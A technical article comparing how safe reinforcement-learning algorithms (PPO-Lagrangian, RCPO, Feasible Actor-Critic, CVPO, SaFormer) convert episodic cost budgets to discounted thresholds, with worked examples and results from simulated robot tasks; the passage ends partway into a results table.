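SafePO is the library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium, and its *Lagrangian Methods* page describes the same arrangement, with a budget of 25, an initial $\lambda$ of 0.001 and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.035. If the robot averages 50 unsafe steps per episode, the rule raises $\lambda$ by $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$. OmniSafe's documentation warns that these settings matter a great deal. A high initial $\lambda$ or learning rate can greatly reduce the robot's reward, and a low one can leave the robot over budget.

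Finally, the program combines the two advantages into one number for each step,

$$\hat A_t = \frac{\hat A^R_t - \lambda\, \hat A^C_t}{1+\lambda},$$

and PPO makes actions with a positive value more likely and actions with a negative value less likely, within limits on how far one update can go. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates from growing with the price. At $\lambda = 9$, cost has 90% of the weight and reward 10%.

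The policy update doesn't weight steps by $\gamma^t$. It can't compute that weight because the buffer returns states, actions and advantages but doesn't record each step's position in its episode.

The optional standardization setting changes the units of $\lambda$. When it is on, the program divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation but only subtracts the mean from the cost advantages. $\lambda$ is then the penalty per unit of cost in standard deviations of reward advantage rather than in units of reward, so two runs with the same $\lambda$ may give up quite different amounts of reward for the same reduction in cost.

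OpenAI's original version probably works in much the same way. Ray and colleagues write the constraint with undiscounted cost and adjust $\lambda$ by gradient descent, which gives the same rule with episodic cost. They built their PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching package, which Zhang and colleagues list among the implementations that omit the weight.

Mixing discounted and undiscounted costs is less risky in PPO-Lagrangian than in CPO, where an implementation might add a discounted prediction to an episodic total. PPO-Lagrangian uses the episodic cost only to determine whether the multiplier $\lambda$ rises or falls, and how fast. If the discounted advantages are all too small by the same factor, $\lambda$ can rise by that factor to compensate. Problems arise when discounting shrinks some costs much more than others.

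### Late violations do count

PPO-Lagrangian penalizes violations late in an episode, even though at $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation at step 900 adds only about 0.0001 to the episode's discounted cost. The violation adds 1 to the undiscounted total, so it raises $\lambda$ as much as a violation at step 0 would. The policy update also penalizes the actions just before the violation at close to full strength.

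The exact gradient of the discounted cost links an action at step $t$ to a violation it causes at step $u$ with weight $\gamma^t \times \gamma^{u-t} = \gamma^u$, which depends only on when the violation occurs. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, the weight is $\gamma^{u-t}$, which depends only on the delay between action and violation. For episodic cost, the weight is always 1.

| Action at step | Violation at step | Weight for discounted cost | Weight in PPO-Lagrangian | Weight for episodic cost |
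|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 890 | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

One policy in the worked example is unsafe for the last 500 steps of each episode. It would easily pass a discounted threshold of 2.5, but under PPO-Lagrangian its episodic cost of 500 raises the Lagrange multiplier at every update. An action at step 700 that keeps the robot out of danger for the rest of the episode avoids a cost of about 95, discounted from that step, and the policy update counts this reduction in full. If the update were weighted by $\gamma^t$, the same reduction would count for less than a thousandth as much as it would at step 0.

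PPO-Lagrangian still fails to connect an action at step 10 with its consequence at step 900, the case in the last row of the table.

### Why the mixture often learns better

Zhang and colleagues studied the missing weight in reinforcement learning with rewards but no costs. They trained simulated robots with PPO in episodes of up to 1,000 steps and ran each setting 30 times.

One group of experiments aimed for the highest undiscounted return, which is what most researchers report. The policy update weighted every step equally, as this goal requires. The critic's discount factor was 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. A factor of 1 matches the goal, but the best factor was always lower, and 1 usually made the results worse.

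High variance is one reason, but Zhang and colleagues argue that there are others. They gave the critic extra simulated transitions from each state to average over, which should reduce variance. This generally did no harm at a discount factor of 0.99, but performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks when the factor was 1. They infer that a critic with a long horizon makes worse predictions for states it hasn't trained on.

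They also tried critics that predict the undiscounted sum of rewards over the next $H$ steps. These usually did best with an $H$ shorter than the episode. When the network also had to predict every horizon up to 1,024 steps, the shorter horizons lost their advantage. This suggests that long-range predictions are hard partly because the internal features they need are hard to learn. A cost critic has the same kind of prediction problem, so these results are a reason to keep it discounted even under an episodic budget, though the experiments didn't include costs.

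In another group of experiments, the goal was the discounted return, so theory required the $\gamma^t$ weight. PPO without the weight still beat PPO with it in 8 of 12 tasks. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues built a version with a second set of outputs. The late steps trained only these outputs directly, and affected the acting policy only through the layers it shared with them. This version beat weighted PPO in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched unweighted PPO in five. The late steps seem to help mainly by giving the network more to learn from.

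That help depends on late steps resembling early ones. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when $\gamma = 0.95$. Ordinary PPO then did far worse than the weighted version in 10 of 12 tasks, because it also learned from the late steps, where the reward favoured the opposite behaviour.

Omitting the discount weight on later steps is an error when the objective is discounted, but it is what the designer wants under an episodic budget, where a violation at step 900 should change the policy as much as one at step 9. With an episodic budget, the bias comes from the discounted critic instead. Zhang and colleagues take the same view of undiscounted reward.

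The mixture weakens PPO-Lagrangian's theoretical basis. As Zhang and colleagues report, Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved that an update with a discounted critic and no $\gamma^t$ weight is not the gradient of any fixed objective. Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which this update produces a policy that performs poorly by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. The policy and the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian therefore don't optimize a shared function of reward and cost, although the usual convergence arguments for Lagrange multipliers assume that they do.

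### A choice whose harm comes 600 steps later

Suppose the robot can take a certain route at step 0. The route earns one extra unit of reward straight away, but it leads to 100 unsafe steps, from step 600 to step 699, and nothing the robot does after step 0 can prevent them. Even a perfect critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives this choice an extra discounted cost of only

$$\sum_{t=600}^{699} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{600} - 0.99^{700}}{0.01} \approx 0.152.$$

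The robot gives up the route only if $0.152\,\lambda$ is more than 1, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 6.6. Without discounting, the cost would be 100, and any $\lambda$ above 0.01 would be enough.

PPO-Lagrangian can raise $\lambda$ to 6.6. The route brings the episodic cost to 100, well over the budget of 25, so $\lambda$ keeps rising for as long as the robot follows that route. With SafePO's learning rate and the plain update rule, three updates would be enough to reach 6.6.

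However, $\lambda$ is a single price for all costs. At 6.6, the robot would give up as much as 6.6 units of reward to avoid one immediate unsafe step, about 650 times the undiscounted price. The overpricing grows quickly with the delay:

| First of the 100 violations | Discounted cost at step 0 | λ needed | Multiple of the undiscounted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 63 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Step 100 | 23 | 0.043 | 4.3 |
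| Step 300 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 32 |
| Step 600 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 656 |
| Step 900 | 0.0075 | 134 | 13,400 |

With $\gamma = 0.999$, a delay of 600 steps would need a multiplier of only 0.019, but the critic would be harder to train.

If the route were the robot's only decision, the wrong penalty would do no harm. But suppose the episode also has 25 shortcuts, each earning 0.5 units of reward and causing one immediate unsafe step. The best policy with an episodic cost of at most 25 takes every shortcut and never takes the route, earning an extra reward of 12.5.

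PPO-Lagrangian does the opposite. The robot stops taking the shortcuts once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, but keeps taking the route until $\lambda$ reaches 6.6. If $\lambda$ settles there, the robot takes the route in about one episode in four, which brings its mean episodic cost to exactly 25 and its mean extra reward to 0.25. A results table would show that the policy meets its budget, but not that it commits the wrong violations by taking the route instead of the shortcuts.

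A real critic makes the problem worse, because at step 0 it has to distinguish a difference of 0.15 from its own prediction errors and from chance violations over the next few hundred steps. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. If the critic misses the link, the robot keeps taking the route, the cost stays at 100 and $\lambda$ keeps rising. At $\lambda = 99$, reward has only 1% of the weight in the update, and the robot has given up most of the useful things it could do nearby while still exceeding its budget.

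The problem is the long delay between the robot's choice and the violations, not how late in the episode the violations occur. If the robot could still turn back at step 590, for the same loss of one unit of reward, a penalty multiplier of 0.017 would be enough to make it turn back. PPO-Lagrangian works well when the robot can still prevent a violation within roughly one effective horizon of it happening. The navigation tasks in Safety Gym probably fit this condition, since a robot can usually steer around a hazard zone shortly before reaching it. The method is poorly suited to tasks where the robot commits itself early, such as when a vehicle sets out with too little charge to get back, or a machine runs hot for an hour and breaks a part much later.

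### A discounted guide to a different constraint

The practice of training a policy with a discounted penalty while enforcing a different constraint is older than Safety Gym. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) wanted to limit quantities such as a robot's average motor torque over a run, to prolong the life of the motors. Such constraints don't always have the step-by-step form that a bootstrapping critic requires.

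RCPO trains the critic and the policy on the discounted sum of $r_t - \lambda c_t$, but updates $\lambda$ using the original constraint, measured from sampled runs. A single critic predicts reward and penalty together, so its target changes whenever $\lambda$ changes. So that the critic can track this target, RCPO updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest.

Tessler and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that satisfies the original constraint, with the main condition that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies it. At a local minimum, no small change to the policy reduces the discounted penalty. Their example is a robot that applies no torque, so its discounted and average torque are both zero. If gradient descent can reach this policy from any starting point, reducing the discounted penalty leads to a policy that satisfies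 the constraint.

The condition can fail when avoiding one violation means accepting another. Suppose the robot has to choose at step 0 between 10 unsafe steps immediately and 100 unsafe steps starting at step 600. Only the first option meets an episodic budget of 25. But its discounted cost is 9.6, against 0.15 for the second, so the policy with the lowest discounted cost exceeds the budget. Each time the robot goes over budget, $\lambda$ rises, but a higher $\lambda$ favors the later violations even more strongly, and no value of $\lambda$ would correct this.

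In the shortcut example, the condition holds because a robot that avoids every violation has zero cost under both criteria. But the theorem guarantees only a policy that satisfies the constraint, not the best such policy, so a reward of 0.25 is consistent with it even though 12.5 was available.

The main experiments limited average torque to 25% in six simulated robots. Average torque under RCPO ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, slightly exceeding the limit on three robots. Tessler and colleagues compared this with fixed penalties, which did not transfer from one robot to another. A penalty of 0.1 cut torque to 14% on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but its reward fell from about 2,990 to roughly zero, while RCPO achieved a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque. The same penalty left the humanoid over the limit, at 28.5%.

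These tasks test the condition only mildly, because a robot applies torque at every step and incurs the cost immediately. A policy with low discounted torque will therefore nearly always have low average torque as well. The robots also trained with PPO, which usually omits the $\gamma^t$ weight. If this implementation omitted it, the policy update didn't follow the gradient of the discounted penalty, which the theorem uses.

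A smaller experiment suggests why training on a discounted penalty can be useful even though it differs from the actual constraint. A rover had to cross a grid of rocks with a limit on its probability of crashing. Training on the discounted penalty converged faster and more steadily than training directly on the constraint using complete runs, both with a strict limit of 1% and with a loose one of 50%.

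### Measuring the cost when no episode has finished

PPO-Lagrangian needs finished episodes to measure the episodic cost. Fast simulators on GPUs and similar hardware often don't provide them, because they run thousands of robots at once and each robot takes only a few steps between policy updates. Lim and Yoo (2026) address this problem in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. Their basic setup has 2,000 simulated robots that each take 10 steps between updates.

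If all the robots start together, 1,000-step episodes finish only at every hundredth update, so a training run of 500 updates yields five measurements of episodic cost. Between measurements there are no newly finished episodes to average, and one release of OmniSafe stops PPO-Lagrangian if the mean episode cost is not a valid number. Reusing the last measurement avoids the error, but the multiplier then responds to outdated information. In Lim and Yoo's settings for TRPO-Lagrangian, the Adam optimizer moves $\lambda$ by roughly 0.035 per update when the signal is steady, so a single measurement could raise $\lambda$ by 3.5 before the next one.

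Even a finished episode's total cost doesn't measure the current policy's cost, because 100 successive policies each controlled 10 of the episode's steps.

Lim and Yoo use staggered resets, a technique developed by others for a different problem with short runs. They divide the robots into 100 groups, so that at any update one group is at step 0 of its episode, the next at step 10, and so on up to step 990. Every batch then covers the whole episode, with 20 robots in each part, and contains only actions chosen by the current policy.

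From such a batch they can put together an estimate of the episodic cost. With $\bar c_t$ for the average cost among the robots that have just passed through step $t$, the undiscounted version is

$$\hat J_T = \sum_{t=0}^{999} \bar c_t.$$

If the 20,000 steps in a batch include 540 unsafe ones, the estimate is $540/20 = 27$, regardless of when in an episode they occurred. The general formula includes a discount factor, which Lim and Yoo allow to be 1 when the budget refers to an undiscounted sum. Their final costs suggest that they used 1 here. Without a safety margin, this estimator produced average episodic costs of 25 to 29 in every configuration, at or slightly above the budget of 25. A limit of 25 on the discounted cost would have allowed an undiscounted cost of about 250 per episode.

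They also test an estimator that averages the cost critic's discounted predictions over all states in the batch and compares the result with a limit expressed on the same scale. Averaging over the whole episode removes most of the bias against late violations. With a perfect critic at $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at either step 500 or step 900 raises the predictions for roughly the hundred steps before it, adding about 0.1 to the average. Only violations near the start count for less, because few states come before them.

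Both estimators still have two sources of error. The first is chance, because each robot's 10 steps represent a 1,000-step episode, so a single unsafe step counts as 100 in that robot's contribution. The second is that earlier policies brought the robots to the positions where each 10-step run starts. Lim and Yoo add a margin for each error to the estimated cost before comparing it with the budget. They calculate the first margin from a statistical bound. For the second, they use two small neural networks to estimate how much more or less likely the current policy would have been to reach those positions.

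The tasks are simplified versions of Safety Gym's goal tasks, with a budget of 25. The results below are for CPO, which needs a measured cost, as the Lagrangian methods do.

| Setup | Robots | Point: reward | Point: cost | Car: reward | Car: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common start, last finished-episode cost | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 65.9 |
| Staggered, sampled costs | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 28.6 |
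| Staggered, sampled costs, margins | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| Staggered, sampled costs | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 26.5 |
| Staggered, sampled costs, margins | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Staggered, critic predictions, margins | 8,000 | 20.6 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 26.4 |

Staggering the robots and measuring the cost at every update cut the cost by more than half. The margins then brought it under the budget, but reduced the reward sharply with 2,000 robots and much less with 8,000. The statistical bound implies this difference, because one of its two terms adds about 4.3 to the estimated cost with 2,000 robots but only 1.1 with 8,000.

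Most of the reduction in cost came from the margin for chance. On the Point task with 2,000 robots, it alone lowered the cost from 27.1 to 17.4, while the margin for starting positions alone lowered it only to 25.8. Lim and Yoo say that tasks in which the starting positions depend more on earlier policies would be a better test of the margin for starting positions. The critic-based estimator still exceeded the budget in several configurations, because neither margin allows for errors in the critic.

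For the same number of simulated steps, training with short runs generally reached lower rewards than training with full episodes. But with 8,000 robots, it reached comparable rewards in much less time and kept closer to the cost limit.

Staggered resets correct only the total cost that the algorithm compares with the budget. These experiments still used a discount factor of 0.99, and with runs of 10 steps, an action's effects after the run ends can affect the policy update only through the critic's predictions.

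## Off-policy algorithms: converting an episode budget into a discounted threshold

Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, an off-policy algorithm usually trains on small random batches from a replay buffer, which stores past steps. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the buffer holds 500,000 steps and each batch contains 256. The steps in a batch come from many episodes and versions of the policy, so their costs don't add up to the cost of any one episode.

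The algorithm can still apply the cost critic to each state in the batch and average the predictions. A common rule for the Lagrange multiplier is then

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,\bigl(\overline{Q_C} - d_\gamma\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\overline{Q_C}$ is the average prediction for the current policy's actions and $d_\gamma$ is the episodic budget converted to the critic's discounted scale.

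### The formula

Suppose a policy uses its whole episodic budget $d$, and its expected cost is the same on every step. Each of the $T$ steps then has an expected cost of $d/T$, and the discounted cost from the start is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{T\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The table applies this usual conversion formula to a budget of 25 in a 1,000-step episode. The last column gives the number of evenly spread unsafe steps the constraint would allow if the designer used 25 as the discounted threshold without converting it.

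| Discount factor | Converted threshold | Unsafe steps allowed without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 | 126 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 40 |

*Feasible Actor-Critic* derives the formula in an appendix, explicitly assuming that costs occur uniformly. It limits the robot's rate of unsafe steps to 10%. For long episodes $\gamma^T$ is negligible, so the threshold is this rate times the effective horizon, $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$.

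Without conversion, this limit would have no effect, because it allows 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode and the discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ can never exceed 100.

### Uneven costs and shorter episodes

The formula goes badly wrong in the worked example with 500 late violations, but it can also mislead when violations are only moderately uneven. Suppose there are no hazards near the robot's starting position, so its first 100 steps are always safe and its violations are spread evenly over the other 900. A policy with 25 unsafe steps then has a discounted cost of about 1.0, so the usual threshold of 2.5 would allow about 61 unsafe steps.

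The threshold is instead too strict if the violations all fall in the first half of the episode. Twenty-five of them then have a discounted cost of about 5.0, so a threshold of 2.5 allows only about 13. A designer who knew the timing in advance could calculate the right threshold, but the timing depends on the policy and changes during training.

The formula also needs the right episode length. If episodes end at step 200 and the budget is still 25 unsafe steps per episode, the correct threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ is

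$$\frac{25\,(1-0.99^{200})}{200\times 0.01} \approx 10.8.$$

A threshold calculated for 1,000 steps would be 2.5 and would allow only about six evenly spread violations. If episode length varies with the robot's behaviour, for example because episodes end when it falls, no fixed threshold is right throughout training. A limit on the violation rate is less sensitive to length. For a 10% rate, the threshold is 10 for 1,000-step episodes and 8.7 for 200-step ones.

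Many critics also predict costs beyond the time limit. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the critic's training target adds the discounted prediction for the next state, even at the last step. For a robot that is unsafe on one step in eight, such a critic predicts a cost of 12.5 from the start of a 200-step episode, because the prediction includes costs after the episode ends. The threshold should then be 12.5 instead of 10.8. With 1,000 steps, the difference at the start is negligible.

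### Starting states and stored states

The formula gives a threshold for the discounted cost from the start of an episode, but the multiplier rule above averages the critic's predictions over stored states from all parts of many episodes. This mismatch removes much of the problem with timing.

Write $V_t$ for the expected prediction of a perfect critic at step $t$. Each prediction is the cost of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the next prediction, so the expected cost at step $t$ is $V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$. Adding this up over the episode gives

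$$J_T = T(1-\gamma)\,\bar V + \gamma\,(V_0 - V_T),$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of $V_0$ to $V_{T-1}$. If the last term is small, the episodic cost is about $T(1-\gamma)$ times the average prediction. For 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 10, so a budget of 25 corresponds to an average prediction of 2.5. The threshold is the same as before, but this argument doesn't assume that costs are evenly spread.

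The next table compares the two ways of using the critic. The last column assumes that a robot that is unsafe when time runs out would stay unsafe.

| Unsafe steps | Episodic cost | Prediction at the start | Average, critic stops at step 1,000 | Average, critic looks past step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| First 25 | 25 | 22.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Last 25 | 25 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 12.4 |
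| Last 500 | 500 | 0.65 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

The policy with 500 late violations has a starting prediction well below the threshold of 2.5, but its average prediction over the episode is about twenty times the threshold. Averaging undercounts violations in the first hundred or so steps, because few states come before them and so few predictions include them. Even so, an average of 2.5 allows at most 79 unsafe steps, while a starting prediction of 2.5 allows up to 633.

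Whether the critic includes costs after the time limit matters more here. The policy that is unsafe on its last 25 steps meets the episodic budget, but the critic's average prediction for it is 12.4, five times the threshold. Most of that predicted cost comes from violations that would happen after the episode ends.

The equation holds only for states that the current policy visits, and the buffer also contains states from older policies. Suppose the robot spends 17 steps of each episode inside hazard zones. The critic predicts a future cost of 12 from inside a zone and 1.5 from elsewhere. Over the robot's current episodes the average is 1.7, which correctly corresponds to about 17 unsafe steps. But if earlier, less careful policies filled the buffer, 20% of the stored states might lie inside hazard zones. The batch average would then be 3.6, and $\lambda$ would rise even though the robot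 is within its budget. The batch average can also be too low when the robot has just started to visit a dangerous area that is rare in the buffer.

### A limit in every state

*Feasible Actor-Critic* applies the cost threshold to each state instead of to an average over states. It replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that gives each state its own $\lambda(s)$, which rises wherever the predicted cost exceeds the threshold. Many safe states therefore can't offset a dangerous one. In states where no policy can meet the threshold, the multiplier keeps growing, and the method treats a very large value as a sign that the state is infeasible.

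A limit in every state also gives a much better guarantee about episodic cost. If a perfect critic's prediction is at most $d_\gamma$ in every state the policy visits, the equation above implies

$$J_T \le d_\gamma\,\bigl(1 + (T-1)(1-\gamma)\bigr).$$

For a threshold of 10, this is about 110 unsafe steps per episode, no matter when they occur, which is close to the intended 100. For a threshold of 2.5, it is about 27. However, the constraint also excludes some policies that meet the episodic budget, such as the one that is unsafe only on its first 25 steps.

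The experiments used two Safety Gym tasks, one in which the Point robot presses buttons and one in which the Car robot reaches goals. With the method, the robots were unsafe on 6.4% and 6.1% of steps, well below the limit of 10%. They went over the limit in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 and 69 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The extra safety reduced reward from 18.8 to 17.1 in the button task and from 12.5 to 7.5 in the goal task.

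The same experiments offer a rough check of the conversion. In the button task, TRPO-Lagrangian was unsafe on 10.5% of steps. A histogram of its predicted discounted costs over a batch of states peaked at about 10, as the formula implies for that rate.

### The conversion in CVPO

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization, or CVPO, uses the converted threshold in a different kind of policy update. FSRL, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of it. For each stored state, the program samples 16 actions from the current policy and gives each one a weight proportional to

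$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $Q_R$ is the predicted reward and $\eta$, here a temperature rather than a step size, controls how strongly the weights favour the best actions. The program adjusts $\lambda$ to bring the weighted average of the predicted costs down to the threshold, and $\eta$ to keep the weighted actions close to the current policy. It then trains the policy to imitate the actions with high weights.

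The program calculates the threshold with the formula above, using the maximum number of steps in an episode. It recalculates the threshold if the user changes the budget, but not if episodes are shorter than the maximum.

The developers knew about this weakness. In the README for their original code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* page, they write that episodes should have a fixed length to keep the cost estimate stable. Partly for this reason, they modified the test environments so that episodes end only at the step limit. A user who applies CVPO to a task whose episodes can end early has to make a similar change or accept a threshold that doesn't match the budget.

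Liu and colleagues include CVPO only for comparison, but their results provide a useful test of the conversion. The table shows the mean episodic costs of CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian on the navigation tasks. SAC, or Soft Actor-Critic, is a widely used off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Liu and colleagues ran the FSRL version of CVPO and the OmniSafe version of SAC-Lagrangian. The OmniSafe version sets $\lambda$ from measured episodes, so it needs no conversion.

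| Task | Episodic budget | CVPO: cost | CVPO: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: cost | SAC-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Car, goal | 25 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 25.9 | 34.8 |
| Point, button | 25 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 32.6 |
| Point, goal | 15 | 17.8 | 26.4 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Point, goal | 5 | 7.3 | 25.8 | 5.1 | 17.6 |

CVPO's costs are within 1.5 of the budget of 25 in all three tasks. The conversion therefore seems to work well here, probably because the robot makes similar trips throughout the episode and the program averages over stored states.

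CVPO did worse with the smaller budgets, exceeding the budget of 15 by 2.8 and the budget of 5 by 2.3. The conversion divides the budget by ten, so an error of 0.1 in the critic's average prediction corresponds to one unsafe step per episode. On the discounted scale, both overshoots are therefore errors of less than 0.3, which a critic could easily make. An error of the same size is also a larger fraction of a smaller budget.

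In the five speed-limit tasks, CVPO's costs were between 2.1 and 19.2, all below the budget of 25. One possible reason is that several of these robots can fall, which ends the episode early and would make the program's threshold too strict. HalfCheetah, which doesn't end episodes after a fall in the standard version of the task, had the highest cost. But CVPO also learned the humanoid task poorly, with about half the reward of SAC-Lagrangian, so its low cost there may reflect slow movement.

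### An unconverted budget in a 2026 paper

Liu and colleagues' method keeps costs far below what its printed, unconverted constraint allows. In the navigation tasks, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and under the printed rule it would stay at 0 until the average predicted cost passed 25, or about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

However, when Liu and colleagues removed the safety guidance from their SAC version and kept only the multiplier, the cost on the Point goal task was 22.4, close to the episodic limit. This is probably because they built their method on OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its multiplier using the measured episodic cost. Their code may still use that rule, although the paper gives a different one.

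The guidance takes effect only when an action's predicted cost exceeds the limit. On the discounted scale, a prediction of 25 corresponds to about 29 consecutive unsafe steps ahead, which should be rare. Yet adding the guidance reduced the cost on the Point goal task from 22.4 to 12.6, so it must have taken effect much more often.

A correction term may explain this. Before comparing a prediction with the limit, the method subtracts the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average cost measured in recent episodes. The printed formula discounts the measured cost, so the correction leaves the scale unchanged. But if the program uses the undiscounted episodic cost from its log, the correction converts the prediction to the undiscounted scale. Suppose the average prediction is 2.5 and the measured episodic cost is 25. The program then subtracts −22.5, which raises a prediction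 of 2.5 to 25, the limit. This would work no matter when costs occur or how long episodes last, as long as the measurement is up to date.

Liu and colleagues call the correction a heuristic because its two averages cover different states and different remaining episode lengths. Only their code could show which version of the measured cost they used.

### Setting the multiplier from measured episodes

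An off-policy algorithm can avoid the conversion if it runs new episodes during training. It can train the critic and the policy on stored steps but set $\lambda$ from the undiscounted cost of recent episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian does. OmniSafe does this for SAC-Lagrangian.

In FSRL, CVPO converts the budget, but the Lagrangian methods compare the measured training cost with the unconverted limit. In the developers' earlier code, the off-policy Lagrangian methods instead updated $\lambda$ from the critic's predictions, following OpenAI's version of SAC. According to the old README, studies suggested that using measured costs would be more stable, but the developer had not tried it.

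*Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) also uses measured costs. It defines the constraint on the total undiscounted cost of a run and adjusts the multiplier using only episodes from the latest round of training. Older episodes stay in the buffer for training the critics.

Their other experiments suggest why using a measured cost is safer than relying on a critic. They subtracted a fixed penalty for each unsafe step from the reward and trained SAC and TD3, another common off-policy algorithm. In every Safety Gym environment with Point or Car, both algorithms' critics underestimated the discounted return. If a cost critic makes such an error and the algorithm compares its output with a threshold, the error effectively changes the budget. If the algorithm compares the measured cost with the threshold instead, a critic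 that predicts half the true cost everywhere leads only to a higher $\lambda$.

In their constrained experiments, Markowitz and colleagues set the target at half the cost of an agent that ignores safety. Their own method and the constrained versions of SAC and TD3 all reached the target, but SAC and TD3 earned less reward. This fits the idea that measured costs keep the budget accurate even when the critics are poor, though poor critics still lead to worse decisions within that budget.

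Measured episode costs are often out of date, because off-policy algorithms may update the policy many times between finished episodes. They are also noisy. On the Point goal task, SAC-Lagrangian's episodic cost had a standard deviation of 24.4 in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the mean of four such episodes has a standard error of about 12, half the budget. A batch of 256 critic predictions is available at every update and usually varies less, but its errors are harder to detect.

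A measured cost also doesn't ensure that $\lambda$ rises fast enough. In the HalfCheetah speed task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 195.3 and a standard deviation of 389.3 over five trained policies with 100 test episodes each. This is almost exactly what would result if one policy broke the speed limit on about 976 of every 1,000 steps and the other four hardly ever did. The failed run was far over budget by any criterion, so neither converting the budget nor leaving it unconverted could have caused the failure.

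Because the algorithm uses one total per episode, it also can't set a separate multiplier for each state, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does. That would require many measured episodes from every state. The policy still learns from a discounted critic, so it can miss long-delayed harm, as with PPO-Lagrangian.

Offline algorithms can't measure new episodes during training, so those with a discounted cost critic have to convert the budget.

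## SaFormer: the same offline algorithms tested under both criteria

An offline algorithm could avoid converting the budget by training its cost critic with a discount factor of 1, so that the critic predicts undiscounted cost. *SaFormer* tests this with two existing algorithms, BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ. It compares them with its own method, which needs no bootstrapping, at cost discount factors of 0.99 and 1. In the undiscounted setting, both critic-based algorithms exceeded the limit on every dataset.

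### Learning a cost critic from recorded data

Offline training is difficult mainly because the new policy may choose actions that the recorded data don't contain. The critic's training target includes its own prediction for the action that the new policy would take in the next state. If no recorded run took that action there, the prediction is a guess. An online agent would try the action and correct the prediction, but an offline algorithm can't, so the error remains and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states.

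BCQ deals with this by imitating the recorded actions, adjusting them slightly and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, in such combinations, staying close to the records can conflict with staying under the cost limit if the records contain unsafe actions.

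Their own algorithm, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe by training the cost critic to predict a cost above the limit for them. The reward critic then counts the future reward after any over-limit action as zero, and the policy is trained to choose the most rewarding action among the rest. In the original tests, the limit applied to the discounted motor torque of three simulated robots, and CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian while meeting the limit. The theory behind CPQ assumes a discount factor below 1.

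### Predicting actions from the cost still allowed

SaFormer uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action from the last 20 steps. Its inputs include the cost limit, the cost still allowed and the reward still wanted. During training, the cost still allowed at each step is the cost that the recorded episode went on to incur, so the network learns from sums of real costs instead of its own predictions.

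When the robot runs, the allowance starts at the limit and shrinks by the cost of each step. The program samples 128 reward targets that fit the remaining allowance, and an action for each. A second transformer, also trained on recorded sums, predicts the cost that would follow each action. The program discards actions whose predicted cost exceeds the allowance and takes the remaining action with the highest reward target. The same subtraction works in the discounted setting if each recorded cost is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ in advance.

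At one cost limit, 4,215, the filter reduced the cost from 4,305 to 4,204, bringing it under the limit. It also reduced the reward from 11,442 to 9,122.

### The results in both settings

The comparison uses HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot. The cost of a step is the total torque command across its joints, so every step has a cost, typically a little over 4. Limiting this cost is meant to make the motors last longer, and a motor wears as much at the end of a run as at the start.

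The records come from D4RL, a public collection of runs that was not designed around torque limits. The "medium" dataset comes from a moderately good policy, "medium-replay" from training such a policy, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of moderate and expert runs. Both settings use all three datasets. The discounted limit is always 400. The undiscounted limit is 4,300, except on the medium dataset, where it is 4,490 because nearly all the recorded costs exceed 4,300.

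Decision Transformer, the sequence model that SaFormer extends, ignores cost and serves as a reference.

| Dataset | Method | Discounted cost | Reward | Episodic cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
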